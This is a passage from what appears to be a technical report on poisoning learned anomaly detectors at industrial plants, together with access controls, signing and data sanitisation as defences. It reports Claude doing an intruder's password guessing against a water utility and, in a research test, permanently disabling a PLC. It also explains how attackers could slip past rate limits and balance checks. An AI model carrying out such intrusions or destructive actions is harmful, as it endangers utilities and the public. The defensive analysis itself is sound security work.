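Suppose the attacker keeps access from one month to the next with probability $q$, needs $m$ months to poison the detector, and then succeeds with probability $s$. Let $V_{\text{now}}$ be what the attacker gains from sabotage today and $V_{\text{blind}}$ the gain from the same sabotage with a blinded detector. Waiting pays only if

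$$q^m \, s \, V_{\text{blind}} > V_{\text{now}}.$$

Suppose the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of losing access each month and the poison always works. If the poisoning takes eight months, as some of the simulated attacks on SWaT would with monthly retraining, the attacker has a 43 per cent chance of still having access at the end. Poisoning is then worthwhile only if blinding the detector makes the sabotage at least 2.3 times as valuable. For the attack that would take almost three years, the factor is 40. Daily retraining would shorten that attack to five weeks and reduce the factor to about 1.13. The 10 per cent is invented, but for any similar figure the sceptic's argument is much stronger for a plant that seldom retrains.

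A plant without a learned detector gives the attacker nothing to blind. In that case $V_{\text{blind}}$ equals $V_{\text{now}}$ and waiting never pays.

An attacker who wants immediate disruption would waste time by poisoning a model, since recent attacks on American waterworks caused it by simpler means. On 30 July 2026 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a warning, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*. Attackers had reached the controllers over the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor the equipment and in some cases could not control it. Utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July, and Cybersecurity Dive later put the number of states at 12. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure, and CISA adds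 that some places had to tell residents to boil their water.

### Access that stops short of the equipment

Many people with write access to the training data can't damage the plant directly. For example, an intruder who steals a data engineer's password can rewrite a year of tank levels but can't open a valve. In the invented waterworks, five of the eleven roles could change training data but couldn't tamper with a sensor, a PLC or a pump.

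*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an intruder who gained roughly this access in January 2026. The intruder broke into the business network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, and used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. Claude identified a server that links plant data to the business systems and tried a long list of passwords on it, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder entered the operational technology (OT) network. An intruder with access only to the business network can't sabotage the pumps, but could alter any training data that the utility had exported there.

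Poisoning an anomaly detector so that it misses attacks is often useless to an intruder who can't then attack the plant, unless they have an accomplice on site or expect to gain further access later. This limitation applies less to models whose output people act on. If a maintenance model has been trained to ignore the signs of a failing generator, the generator may fail without further action by the attacker. Fraud is another exception. A customer who under-reports electricity use wants the utility's theft detector to miss it, and breaking the meter would defeat the purpose.

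An intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, apparently had access to model training and wanted to disrupt it. In October 2024 ByteDance said it had dismissed the intern for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's model. It said its commercial models were unaffected and that online accounts had greatly exaggerated the damage. Reuters reported in November that the company was suing the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, over alleged tampering with code. These are one side's allegations, and they describe an attempt to make training fail rather than to teach a model a chosen error. An intern could probably do the same to a manufacturer's model without access to the factory floor.

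### Quicker ways to hide an attack

Kravchik and colleagues argue that the main reason to poison a detector first is that serious physical damage is otherwise hard to hide from it. They also point out that states often attack industrial control systems, so it is reasonable to assume the attacker knows the detector well.

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, shows that some attackers take great trouble to stay hidden. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) explains that an early version took over the controllers of the system that protected the centrifuges. The malicious code controlled whether the plant's own program ran while it tried to raise the gas pressure enough to damage the rotors. According to *Communications of the ACM*, Stuxnet also recorded normal pressures, temperatures and rotor speeds and played them back to the supervisory computers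 during the attack.

Routine centrifuge failures at Natanz also helped hide Stuxnet. The Institute for Science and International Security, in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, cites officials who said that up to ten per cent of the centrifuges could fail in a year. Operators were used to seeing broken machines on their screens.

This is good evidence of motive but weak evidence that an attacker would choose poisoning, because replaying old readings is closer to evasion, where no model has to learn from the false data. Langner also finds that the attackers later switched to a much simpler method, changing the rotor speeds, and suggests that they no longer cared much about detection. Even attackers patient enough for a slow, well-hidden attack may therefore lose interest in it.

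The attacker at Maroochy Shire in Australia, who had worked for the contractor that installed the council's new sewerage control system, used a cruder method. Between late January and 23 April 2000, the system suffered lost communications, uncontrollable pumps, false alarms and missing alarms, according to a case study by CyOTE (2025), a US programme on OT security. According to MITRE's *Maroochy Water Breach*, he worked by radio, disabled the alarms at four pumping stations and temporarily locked an investigator out of the network. Raw sewage reached parks, rivers and a hotel. Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* calls it a targeted attack by a knowledgeable person.

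This insider had about as much access as a poisoner could want, but he switched the alarms off instead. The court record in Queensland Judgments lists his convictions on 30 counts, including 26 of using a restricted computer without consent to cause harm and one of causing serious environmental harm. The court sentenced him to two years in prison. In 2002 the Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions but left the sentence in place, and in 2003 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

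Intruders in 2026 altered PLC programs and the data on operators' screens, according to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and five other US agencies. The changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. At one site the intruders overrode only the instructions that held the process within safe limits and left the rest of the program working.

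In all three cases, the attackers hid something from operators and had quicker ways to do it than poisoning. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who lacks those options. Someone who has tampered with one transmitter at a remote tank can't rewrite the PLC program, switch off the detector or replay normal readings for the whole plant, but they can send slightly false levels for months. They would also need to know the plant and its detector very well, and few people with so little access know that much. A former employee whose accounts no longer work might, as might someone with stolen engineering documents.

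### After the intruder leaves

A poisoned model can keep treating a dangerous event as normal after the attacker has lost access, but sabotaging controllers directly can also have lasting effects. The FBI and its partners describe a campaign that began in November 2023, in which attackers compromised at least 75 devices and replaced valid PLC programs with malicious ones. Investigators were still finding the malicious programs in 2026.

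A malicious PLC program is easier to recognise than a poisoned model. An engineer can compare the running program with an approved copy, and any unexplained difference is suspicious. A retrained model is supposed to differ from the previous one, so a difference alone is not evidence of tampering.

How long the poison lasts depends on what the plant trains on. In Kloft and Laskov's detector, once the attacker stops, each accepted honest record removes $1/n$ of the remaining displacement. After $i$ such records the share still left is

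$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^i \approx e^{-i/n},$$

which falls to half after about $0.69n$ records. With one record a second and $n$ equal to 495,000, the number used earlier for SWaT, that takes about four days. An attacker who loses access on Monday would have to find another way to strike by the weekend. Poisoned records in a permanent archive, by contrast, stay in every later training set until somebody removes them. Persistence is therefore a much better reason to edit an archive than to falsify readings for a detector that soon forgets them.

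Poisoning can also pass for drift, even after somebody finds the cause. Sabotage can look like an ordinary fault at first, and at Maroochy the contractor investigated the first attacks as problems with a newly installed system. But a rewritten PLC program, once found, is strong evidence of an intruder, whereas a transmitter that reads 20 mm too high looks like a routine job for a technician, who may well recalibrate it and leave months of false readings in the historian.

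### The missing case

There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning an industrial plant's model. None of the incidents above involved it. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which practitioners reported real poisoning, but they do not say that any of it happened in a plant.

Attackers disrupted waterworks in a dozen states in the summer of 2026 without touching a training set, which supports the sceptic's view that an attacker would not choose to poison. But the public record is a limited guide. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) analysed fifteen disclosed incidents, and a successful poisoning would leave its victim with little to disclose. The detector would fail to raise an alert, and staff would see an overflow with no obvious link to last year's data. Investigators may not look for a link, since the FBI and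 EPA advise utilities to check their PLC programs, logs and device settings for signs of tampering but do not mention training data. Learned detectors that retrain on live plant data are also probably still too rare to have attracted many attackers.

### When breaking in gets cheaper

AI tools are making it easier to gain the access that both sabotage and poisoning need. In September 2026, researchers at Forescout reported that they had used Claude to adapt a known attack on one PLC to a similar PLC. The adapted attack worked, but an expert had to supply missing information and steer Claude away from dead ends. The final stage took eight and a half hours and cost $536 in usage fees. When the researchers tried to extend the attack, Claude permanently disabled the device.

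Forescout's researchers acknowledge that the same expert might have done the job faster and more cheaply alone, and they expect most attackers to prefer easier methods for now. But they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 rather than newer models such as Mythos, which they credit with finding vulnerabilities at scale. With the best models, the job would probably cost less and require less expert help.

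Attackers are already using AI for simpler work. In August 2026, the NSA, CISA and three other agencies published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, which warns about AI-written scripts that pose as monitoring tools and can read and change the memory of PLCs. The agencies judge that AI has dramatically reduced the skill and time needed to write such tools. They also think the attackers are mainly studying their targets and preparing for later disruption, so at least some intruders are willing to wait.

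If an attacker can break into a PLC for a few hundred dollars, spending eight months on poisoning looks even less attractive, which strengthens the sceptic's argument. AI also can't shorten the wait, because the plant decides when to retrain, but it could improve the attacker's other odds. An intruder who loses access may be able to get back in within days, which raises $q$. AI could also help the intruder work out how the plant behaves, which raises $s$. The FBI and its partners found that intruders had copied program files from PLCs before changing them. These files describe how a plant controls its equipment but not how fast its tanks fill, so they supply only part of the simulator a careful poisoner would want.

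Dragos sees no new industrial capabilities in current AI models. It thinks they mainly make OT easier to find for intruders already in a business network. More of those intruders may end up like the one in Monterrey, close to the plant's data but unable to control its equipment.

Dragos also expects firewalls and passwords to become less adequate on their own, and urges plants to invest in monitoring and detection. If plants do this and take their PLCs off the internet, quick sabotage will become harder and more plants will have a detector that an attacker would have reason to poison. A utility whose pumps are reachable from the internet should fix that before it worries about its training data. Poisoning deserves more attention at a plant that has already removed that access and relies on a detector that retrains nightly on the plant's own readings.

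## Restricting write access to data stores, labels and retraining

A detector that retrains on a plant's readings needs a constant supply of new data, so the plant can't lock its training set. But it can decide which people and programs may change the data after a sensor produces them. The usual rule is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

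The main reason given for least privilege was to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer accounts could have made a suspicious change. At the invented waterworks, an investigator who found an altered tank level would have to consider all eleven roles, since each can edit at least some stored records.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend giving people no access at first and adding permissions only when there is a reason to. For sensitive actions, they suggest a lock that needs two keys, held by different people.

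### Separate accounts for people and programs

The shared engineering login accounts for 17 of the waterworks' 37 excess permissions. Nine of those are rights to add or change readings in the historian. The plant can remove them by giving each person a separate account, because a historian, like most databases, can set permissions for each user. The other eight are rights over pumps, PLCs and transmitters. The plant can remove these only if the equipment can distinguish between users, which a lot of old equipment can't do. The plant can block operators from opening the PLC programming software on the engineering workstation, but an operator can get around that by connecting a laptop to the same network.

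A shared login also hides who did what. If someone uses it to change a level, the historian's log shows only that the person knew the engineering password. Separate accounts fix this, but they require a login at every shift change, and they no longer identify who made a change if people share passwords to save time.

Zero trust means checking each request for access instead of trusting everyone inside the network. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, accepts that some plants will keep shared operator accounts. For old systems, the guide suggests physical controls and a procedure for employees who leave. Newer systems can use a password vault, software that stores the shared password and changes it regularly. Many vaults also record who took the password out, which restores some accountability without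 changing the PLC.

Operators reasonably object to strict controls on pumps and valves, because they can't wait for a password reset while a tank overflows. CISA calls emergency access non-negotiable and suggests "break-glass" accounts, which staff use only in an emergency and which expire soon afterwards. These accounts don't need permission to edit last year's tank levels or release a retrained detector, because no emergency requires either. The plant should keep readings from an emergency out of training until somebody has labelled them.

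Programs need their own accounts too, each with only the rights its task requires. In its guidance on AI in OT, CISA advises logging an AI system under an identity distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. The weak point is often the program's password, which may be stored in a configuration file, because anyone who can read that file can act as the program.

### Records that nobody can overwrite

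An append-only historian lets users add records but not change existing ones. This removes edit access, the most common excess permission at the waterworks. If a timestamp is wrong, an administrator adds a correction, and the original record stays in place.

Keeping the original readings alongside any corrections takes little storage. SWaT's 51 values a second, at eight bytes each, come to about 13 gigabytes a year before compression. The plant also has to decide whether to train on the original or the corrected values. If it always uses the latest correction, anyone who can add corrections can still change what the model learns, but keeping the originals makes the change visible and reversible.

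The function for importing old readings creates another gap. Administrators use it after an outage to add missing readings with their original measurement times, but it also lets someone add false records dated last year. An append-only historian therefore needs to store each record's arrival time as well as its measurement time, and to set the arrival time itself. The voting defence that trains one model on each month's data depends on accurate arrival times.

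NSA recommends an append-only, signed database where feasible but accepts that plants may need to delete older data. Whoever sets the deletion rule can remove accurate older readings and so increase the share of recent, possibly false ones. Anyone with administrator rights on the computer that runs the historian may also be able to alter its files directly.

A read-only export protects the historian from the people and programs that prepare the data. The export account can copy readings out but cannot write back, so a mistake or an intruder in the cloud project can damage only the copy. CISA's example of this arrangement is a maintenance model with read-only access to the plant's data. The arrangement requires maintaining a second set of records, which also needs protection because the model trains on it. At the waterworks, narrower roles in the cloud project would remove another 14 excess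 permissions. For instance, labelling staff would be able to write only to a table of labels.

### A second person for labels and new models

If one person proposes a label and another approves it, neither can mark an attack as normal operation alone. The cost is mostly experts' time, so a plant may prefer to check a sample. Suppose the approver checks a random fraction $f$ of the labels and an attacker has changed $m$ of them. The chance that every false label escapes is about

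$$(1-f)^m.$$

If a random 10 per cent of labels are checked, there is a 59 per cent chance that the check misses all of five false labels. It makes more sense to check every label that changes an alert to normal operation and sample only the rest. An approver who sees the same false readings as the labeller may still approve a false label in good faith, so the approver needs other evidence, such as a maintenance record or a call to the operator who was on shift.

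Developers' permissions to choose the data and change the training code are harder to remove, because developers need both to do their work. Two-person release limits what one developer can do with these permissions. The developer proposes a retrained model, and someone who neither selected the data nor wrote the code tests it and puts it into service. The NSA considers new verification necessary each time new data enter a model.

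The tests matter more than the second signature. To reveal a blind spot, they should include the events the plant's operators most fear. The plant can make test cases by altering normal data, as Kravchik and colleagues did. The test data should be stored where the developers cannot write to it.

If approving a retrained model takes 15 minutes, monthly releases require three hours of approval a year and nightly releases require 91. A person who approves a model every morning will probably stop checking carefully. A plant could instead release nightly models automatically when they pass fixed tests, and have someone compare the current model with an older one each week. A poisoned model that passes the tests could then stay in service for up to a week, which may be acceptable if the plant has other alarms.

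### Vendors and network boundaries

Equipment makers and integrators often keep access that they use for only a few hours a month. With expiring access, the plant opens an account for an agreed period and the system closes it afterwards. An equipment maker that needs four hours a month would have access for 48 hours a year instead of 8,760. An integrator with no work that month would have no access.

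CISA recommends sending all remote sessions through a jump host, a hardened computer that serves as the only entry point. It can require a second proof of identity, record the session and limit it to a set time. This causes delays, because somebody has to open the connection when, for example, a pump fails at night. CISA warns that if access comes too late, people may set up unofficial ways around the jump host.

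Changes a vendor makes during a session remain after the vendor's account expires. If the vendor enters a wrong conversion factor for a tank level, every later reading will be wrong. Staff should therefore compare the PLC program before and after each session.

Network segmentation divides a plant's network into parts and restricts traffic between them. It removes write access from people who don't need to be on the control network, such as an office contractor who shares a segment with a PLC. Everyone inside a segment keeps the access they had unless the plant divides that segment further. At the finest level CISA describes, a plant sets read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC, so an operator's screen could read a conversion factor but not change it.

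Segmentation needs maintenance because equipment and connections change. For example, someone might add a cable for a temporary project or write an overly permissive firewall rule. CISA advises plants not to buy equipment that depends on isolation for its security.

One-way transfer through a data diode is stricter. A diode is a hardware device that lets data leave the control network but not enter it. It would have blocked the Monterrey intruder's login attempts, but it would not have protected training data on the business side. CISA recommends pushing data out of OT rather than giving AI systems inbound access, and passing the data through a staging area that the plant audits.

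The receiving computer can't request a lost record again, so the sender has to number the records to make gaps visible, and perhaps repeat them. Getting the model back is a bigger problem, because a detector that watches the control network has to return there after training in the cloud, and the diode can't carry it back. Staff could bring it in on a memory stick, but CISA treats removable media as a significant route for attackers and advises checking the signature on anything that arrives that way. A plant that retrains every night would probably do better to train inside the control network, even though it would then have to maintain the computers and software there.

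### What remains at the waterworks

The next table applies these controls to the invented waterworks. It assumes that the controls work as intended and that the plant moves the labels to where the historian administrator cannot change them. "Before" and "after" are the numbers of roles with each kind of write access.

| Kind of write access | Before | After | Who still has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 5 | 3 | Technician, control engineer, operator |
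| Sensor | 5 | 1 | Technician |
| Transit | 6 | 4 | Technician, control engineer, historian administrator, equipment maker during a session |
| Append | 11 | 5 | Operator, historian administrator, data engineer, export account, cloud administrator |
| Edit | 11 | 2 | Historian administrator, cloud administrator |
| Label | 8 | 4 | Technician, operator, labelling staff, cloud administrator |
| Choose | 5 | 3 | Data engineer, model developer, cloud administrator |
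| Code | 5 | 2 | Model developer, cloud administrator |
| **Total** | **56** | **24** | |

The controls remove 32 of the 37 excess permissions. If the old PLCs and transmitters can't distinguish between users, three more remain: both the control engineer and the operator can still reconfigure a transmitter, and the operator can also still reprogram a PLC. The equipment maker's entry also slightly understates the maker's access, because someone who can rewrite the program of a PLC that drives a pump can also run the pump.

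The five excess permissions that remain all belong to the cloud administrator. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why such permissions are hard to remove. A person can reach a file if they have permission to, if they can change the permissions, or if they can change who may change them. The waterworks can't take these powers away from whoever runs the cloud project, but it can make their use visible by sending the log of permission changes to someone outside the project.

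Approval by a second person covers most of the remaining access to labels, data selection and code. Ten other permissions still let one person enter a false value in the historian as if it were original data. Eight are the remaining permissions over the process, the sensor and the data in transit. The other two are the operator's right to type in laboratory results and the administrator's right to import missing readings.

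In a small waterworks where one person does most of these jobs, the second person would have to come from outside, perhaps from a neighbouring utility. The outsider needs permission to see the data and approve or reject changes, but not to make them.

### Catching a changed record

Some people will always be able to edit stored data, so the plant also needs a way to detect changes, such as comparing hashes. A hash is a fixed-length number calculated from data of any size. The same data always give the same hash, and any change should give a different one.

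A toy formula shows how this works on a series of tank levels. Starting from $h_0 = 0$, each new hash combines the previous one with the next level $x_i$ and keeps the remainder after division by 1,009:

$$h_i = (31\,h_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 1009.$$

| Second | Original level (mm) | Hash | Level after an edit (mm) | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| 2 | 641 | 301 | **700** | 360 |
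| 3 | 643 | **893** | 643 | **704** |

Each hash includes the one before it, so the final hash covers the whole series of levels. The plant keeps that final hash, 893. Months later, somebody changes the second level from 641 to 700. Before the next training run, a program recalculates the hashes, gets 704 instead of 893, and stops.

The editor can easily defeat the toy formula by also changing the third level to 832, which makes the final hash 893 again. Real systems use cryptographic hashes such as SHA-256, which has about $10^{77}$ possible values and whose designers intended such a match to be infeasible to find.

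An editor could also leave the formula alone and replace the stored hash, 893, with 704. To guard against this, the plant uses a secret key to calculate a digital signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. An editor without the secret key can't produce a valid signature for 704. The secret key therefore must not be on the historian or in the cloud project, where an administrator could use it to sign the altered data.

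In a full pipeline, the steps might be as follows.

1. A gateway computer beside the PLC collects an hour of readings, hashes them together with the previous hour's hash, and signs the result.
2. The historian stores the readings, hash and signature, and the export program copies all three.
3. Before training, a program recalculates every hash and checks every signature. If one fails, training stops.
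4. If they all pass, the program lists the exact records, labels, selection rules and code that it will use, with a hash for each. This list defines a dataset version, such as version 42.
5. The person who releases the model signs it together with the version number.

NSA similarly recommends aborting a training run if the database fails its certificate check, and then auditing the whole database for changes. The drawback is that a damaged disk stops training even if nobody has tampered with the data. NSA also recommends signature methods that would withstand a quantum computer, which is sensible for records that a plant may keep for decades.

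Cleaning and rescaling change the data, so the original signature no longer matches the prepared table. The plant can keep the signed originals, rerun the preparation code on them and compare the hash of the result with that of the stored table. This exposes edits to the prepared data, provided the code gives exactly the same output each time.

Keeping earlier versions lets a plant return to a model trained before the data was poisoned. Suppose a plant retrains on the first of each month, and an engineer discovers in December that someone tampered with a transmitter in May. Every model since June has been trained on false level readings. The plant can put the May model back into service, exclude the affected readings and train a new version. A plant that keeps only its last three models would have only poisoned ones.

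The May model may also work badly by December because the plant has drifted. CISA advises setting performance limits below which a plant returns to its non-AI systems. Fixed alarms may be better than an outdated detector while staff prepare its replacement. Backups also need testing, and CISA suggests restoring them on a development system or, if there is none, checking their hashes.

Saltzer and Schroeder had doubts about relying on evidence of tampering. They compared it to putting a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief has to leave visible damage to get in. On a computer, a clever attacker can erase that evidence. Keeping the signing key and a copy of the latest hash elsewhere answers much of this objection, because the attacker would have to break into those places as well.

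A valid signature shows only that a reading hasn't changed since it was signed. During SWaT's twelve-minute falsification of LIT101, a gateway would have signed every false level, and every later check would have passed. The signatures might even have made the false levels harder to question, because staff could mistake a valid signature for proof that a level was correct. Signing inside the sensor would also protect readings sent over the cable, but it wouldn't protect against someone who changes what the sensor measures.

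Old equipment limits how early in the pipeline data can be signed. According to CISA, most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. Many PLCs use protocols such as Modbus and DNP3, whose original versions don't check who sent a message. Secure versions exist, but plants often leave them switched off so that old and new devices can work together. A gateway can wrap the old protocol in an authenticated connection, but the link between the gateway and the PLC remains unprotected.

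CISA considers signing more important than encryption for most control traffic. Encryption can add delays, while a message that is signed but not encrypted remains readable even if a certificate expires, so the plant can keep running. Signing is also the priority for training data, because a false tank-level reading is a bigger problem than a stolen one.

### Flawed platforms and stolen accounts

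Machine-learning software can let people bypass correctly set permissions. A training server usually holds the passwords for both the data store and the model store, so a flaw in the server can give an intruder access to both without an account on either. Many Python tools also save models in the pickle format, which can run commands when someone loads the file. A person who only has permission to upload a model could therefore run commands with the permissions of whoever loads it.

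The platform's own access settings are little help once an intruder controls the platform. A plant can still limit the damage with controls outside the platform, by giving the training server read-only access to the data and checking signatures on a separate computer. It should also keep the server off the internet and update it promptly, which is easier than updating a PLC because a few hours without retraining rarely matter. An intruder on the server could still alter the data in memory after the signature check, and the tests before release are the main chance to catch that.

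An attacker who steals a legitimate account doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. Least privilege limits what the attacker can do with the account, and two-person release, which requires two people to approve each release, means that one stolen account isn't enough. Two-person release helps less if both accounts can be stolen together. Suppose each approver has a 5 per cent chance a year of losing control of their account. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing both in a year is 0.25 per cent. If 1 percentage point of each approver's risk comes from a break-in to the company directory that holds every password, the chance of losing both rises to about 1.2 per cent, nearly five times as high.

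CISA cites the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign, in which intruders stole credentials from Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts. CISA advises plants to keep OT accounts in a separate directory from those for the business network. For the same reason, the person who approves a model should log in through a different directory from the developer's or use a physical security key. CISA notes that plants already often use physical access as a second proof of identity. Letting staff release a model only from a terminal in the control room would follow the same practice and stop a thief who has only passwords.

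### What official guidance and law ask for

Little of this is compulsory. NSA offers its data security sheet of May 2025 as best practice. The sheet is the most specific of the official texts about training data, but it suggests that slow changes in a model's performance are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. This advice is risky for a plant because gradual poisoning is designed to work slowly.

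The guidance on AI in OT that CISA and its partners published in December 2025 recommends that plants control who can view or modify their data, but it states that all its recommendations are voluntary. The zero-trust guide of April 2026 is mainly for US government organisations, though any plant can use it. It covers access to control systems in detail but doesn't mention data poisoning, so plants have to work out for themselves how to apply its advice to labels and retraining.

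CISA lists IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, among the standards its guide follows. Under the series, plants group equipment into zones and control the connections between them. It also covers user identification and permissions. A company must follow it only where a law, a contract or the company's own policy requires it. Its controls can protect a historian, but a plant that follows them won't necessarily have checked its cloud training project. CISA also finds that current international standards for AI mostly suit ordinary IT and that standards for AI in OT are lacking.

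The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to restrict write access. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Their technical protections must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article doesn't prescribe append-only storage, signatures or two-person release. An employee who misuses a valid account may not count as an unauthorised third party, although the sentence on poisoning doesn't repeat that phrase.

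Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning in service to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A detector that retrains only on readings it didn't flag has this kind of feedback loop, because its past decisions select its future training data. It is uncertain whether a court would call a poisoned detector's output "biased". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the difficulty of putting these provisions into practice and aims to help the people who write the technical standards.

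Those standards are late, which is partly why the EU has postponed the duty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moves the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Factory machinery now follows a separate route, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by that date.

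Many industrial models will fall outside the duty. In the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, the Act treats an AI system as high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Union has narrowed that term to components whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A model that only improves efficiency doesn't count, but a detector that warns of a dangerous tank level might. A recital of the original Act excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so a detector meant only to find intruders could be exempt.

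The high-risk rules will apply to systems already in service before the start date only if their design changes significantly after it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private utility that installs a detector before December 2027 and never significantly redesigns it may therefore never have to meet Article 15.

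## Checking and filtering data before training

Even after a plant restricts its accounts and signs its records, a few people and devices can still enter false readings as original data. The plant may catch these readings through sanitisation, which means checking, rejecting or correcting data before a model trains on them. The NSA recommends sanitisation before every training run.

Every check compares new data with something the plant already trusts, such as a transmitter's range, the laws of physics, last month's readings or records that an engineer has verified. An attacker who knows what a check compares against can try to craft data that passes, and this takes little effort if the attacker can change the trusted reference itself.

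### Limits set by the equipment

A range limit rejects values that the equipment should never produce, such as a level outside LIT101's operating range. Engineers only need to know the range to set the limit, and poisoned data can't move it. The check would also discard the hours at the start of the SWaT recording when the tank was still filling, which helps unless the detector is meant to recognise a start-up. It would miss the attack that held the reading at 700 mm, which is within the range.

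A rate limit rejects readings that change too fast. For example, in a hypothetical tank with a floor area of 1.5 square metres, 1.5 litres of water raise the level by 1 mm. If the inlet delivers at most 30 litres a minute, the level can't rise by more than 20 mm a minute. In one of the SWaT attacks that Kravchik and colleagues simulated, the reported level rises by 1 mm every second, which is three times too fast for this tank. An attacker who knows the limit can avoid rejection by raising the reported level more slowly.

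The design of the detector in that study limits what poisoning can hide. The team scaled the training data to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the network's last layer can produce only values between −1 and 1. However much poisoned data the detector learns from, it can't reconstruct a reading far outside −1 to 1, so it will still raise an alert. This leaves a margin on each side equal to half the normal range. Some of that margin is necessary to allow for legitimate drift, but an attacker can use it too.

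### The water balance of a tank

Physical laws make stronger checks because they connect several sensors. Water that flows into a tank and doesn't flow out must raise the level. If $A$ is the floor area, $h_t$ the level, and $q^{\text{in}}_t$ and $q^{\text{out}}_t$ the flows during a time step of length $\Delta t$, then

$$A\,(h_t - h_{t-1}) = (q^{\text{in}}_t - q^{\text{out}}_t)\,\Delta t.$$

Adding up all the steps since the check began gives a running mismatch between the reported level and the level that the flow meters imply:

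$$M_t = (h_t - h_0) - \frac{\Delta t}{A}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left(q^{\text{in}}_k - q^{\text{out}}_k\right).$$

$M_t$ stays near zero when the sensors report accurately. Suppose 30 litres a minute flow into the example tank and 24 flow out, so the level rises by 4 mm a minute. An attacker who controls the level transmitter adds another 1 mm to the reported level each minute.

| Minutes | Level implied by the flows (mm) | Reported level (mm) | Mismatch (mm) |
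|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 0 |
| 10 | 640 | 650 | 10 |
| 30 | 720 | 750 | 30 |
| 60 | 840 | 900 | 60 |

A check on single minutes would accept the extra millimetre, which could easily be noise. A limit of 20 mm on the running total exposes the attack after about 20 minutes, because the extra millimetres add up while noise tends to cancel out over an hour. A frozen reading fails much sooner. If the attacker holds the reading at 700 mm with the outflow pump off and the inlet open, as in the SWaT attack, the mismatch in this tank grows by 20 mm a minute and reaches 240 mm after twelve minutes.

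To hide the slow attack, the attacker also has to falsify a flow. One millimetre a minute corresponds to 1.5 litres, so the inflow meter would have to report 31.5 litres instead of 30, or the outflow meter 22.5 instead of 24. If the outflow goes to a second tank, falsifying it makes that tank fill faster than its own balance allows, so the attacker would need to falsify that tank's level transmitter too. The inflow meter is the easier choice if nothing upstream measures the same water. Even then, the attacker can add false inflow only while the valve is open, unless they can also falsify the valve's state.

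Controllers add to the difficulty because they react to false readings and disturb other signals, as Kravchik and colleagues found in the simulated chemical plant. Someone with edit access to the archive can make the level and both flows agree, so the balance check works better against a tampered transmitter than against an altered database. The check can't detect someone who runs the pumps oddly, because the readings are then true.

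Meter errors also add up. An inflow meter that reads 1 per cent high overstates the flow by 0.3 litres a minute, which produces a mismatch of 12 mm an hour, or 288 mm a day. Suppose the plant corrects for the meter's usual error, restarts the sum every day and tolerates a mismatch of 20 mm. An attacker can then shift the recorded level by almost 20 mm a day, because each morning's false level becomes the new starting point. After ten days the reading is wrong by nearly 200 mm, though it has passed every daily check. A transmitter that always reads 50 mm too high also passes, because the balance detects only changes in the error. Finding a constant error requires an independent measurement of the level, for instance with a dipstick.

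### Filters that learn what is normal

Engineers can't write an equation for every relationship in a plant, so many filters estimate normal behaviour from the data and remove outliers. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters on models that sort records into two classes.

| Filter | Removes records that | Assumption about the poison |
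|---|---|---|
| L2 | Lie far from the average of their class | It is far from ordinary data |
| Slab | Lie far from that average along the line between the two class averages | It differs in the direction that separates the classes |
| Loss | Fit badly with a model trained on all the data | It is hard to learn |
| SVD | Depart from the few main patterns of variation | It breaks patterns that clean data follow |
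| k-NN | Lie far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | It is isolated |

A plant's detector usually trains on one class, normal operation, so the slab filter has no direct counterpart there. The k-NN filter has a weakness when a historian stores a record every second. Many of the records from SWaT's frozen 700 mm level, for example, will be nearly identical, so each will have far more than five close neighbours and none will look isolated.

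Robust statistics limit the influence of odd values without having to identify them. If a tank's average level is 700 mm on six days of a week and a false 840 mm on the seventh, the mean for the week is 720 mm but the median is still 700 mm. The median is reliable only while most values are correct, so it fails once four of the seven days are false. It therefore offers little protection against a transmitter that reports false levels all month, unless the plant trains on a much longer history.

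### Testing a batch by its effect

A plant can also check data by measuring their effect on the model. Reject on Negative Impact, an earlier method, trains the model with and without each new record and discards the record if it makes the model worse on a trusted test set. This takes at least one training run per record, and one poisoned record among thousands may have too small an effect to detect.

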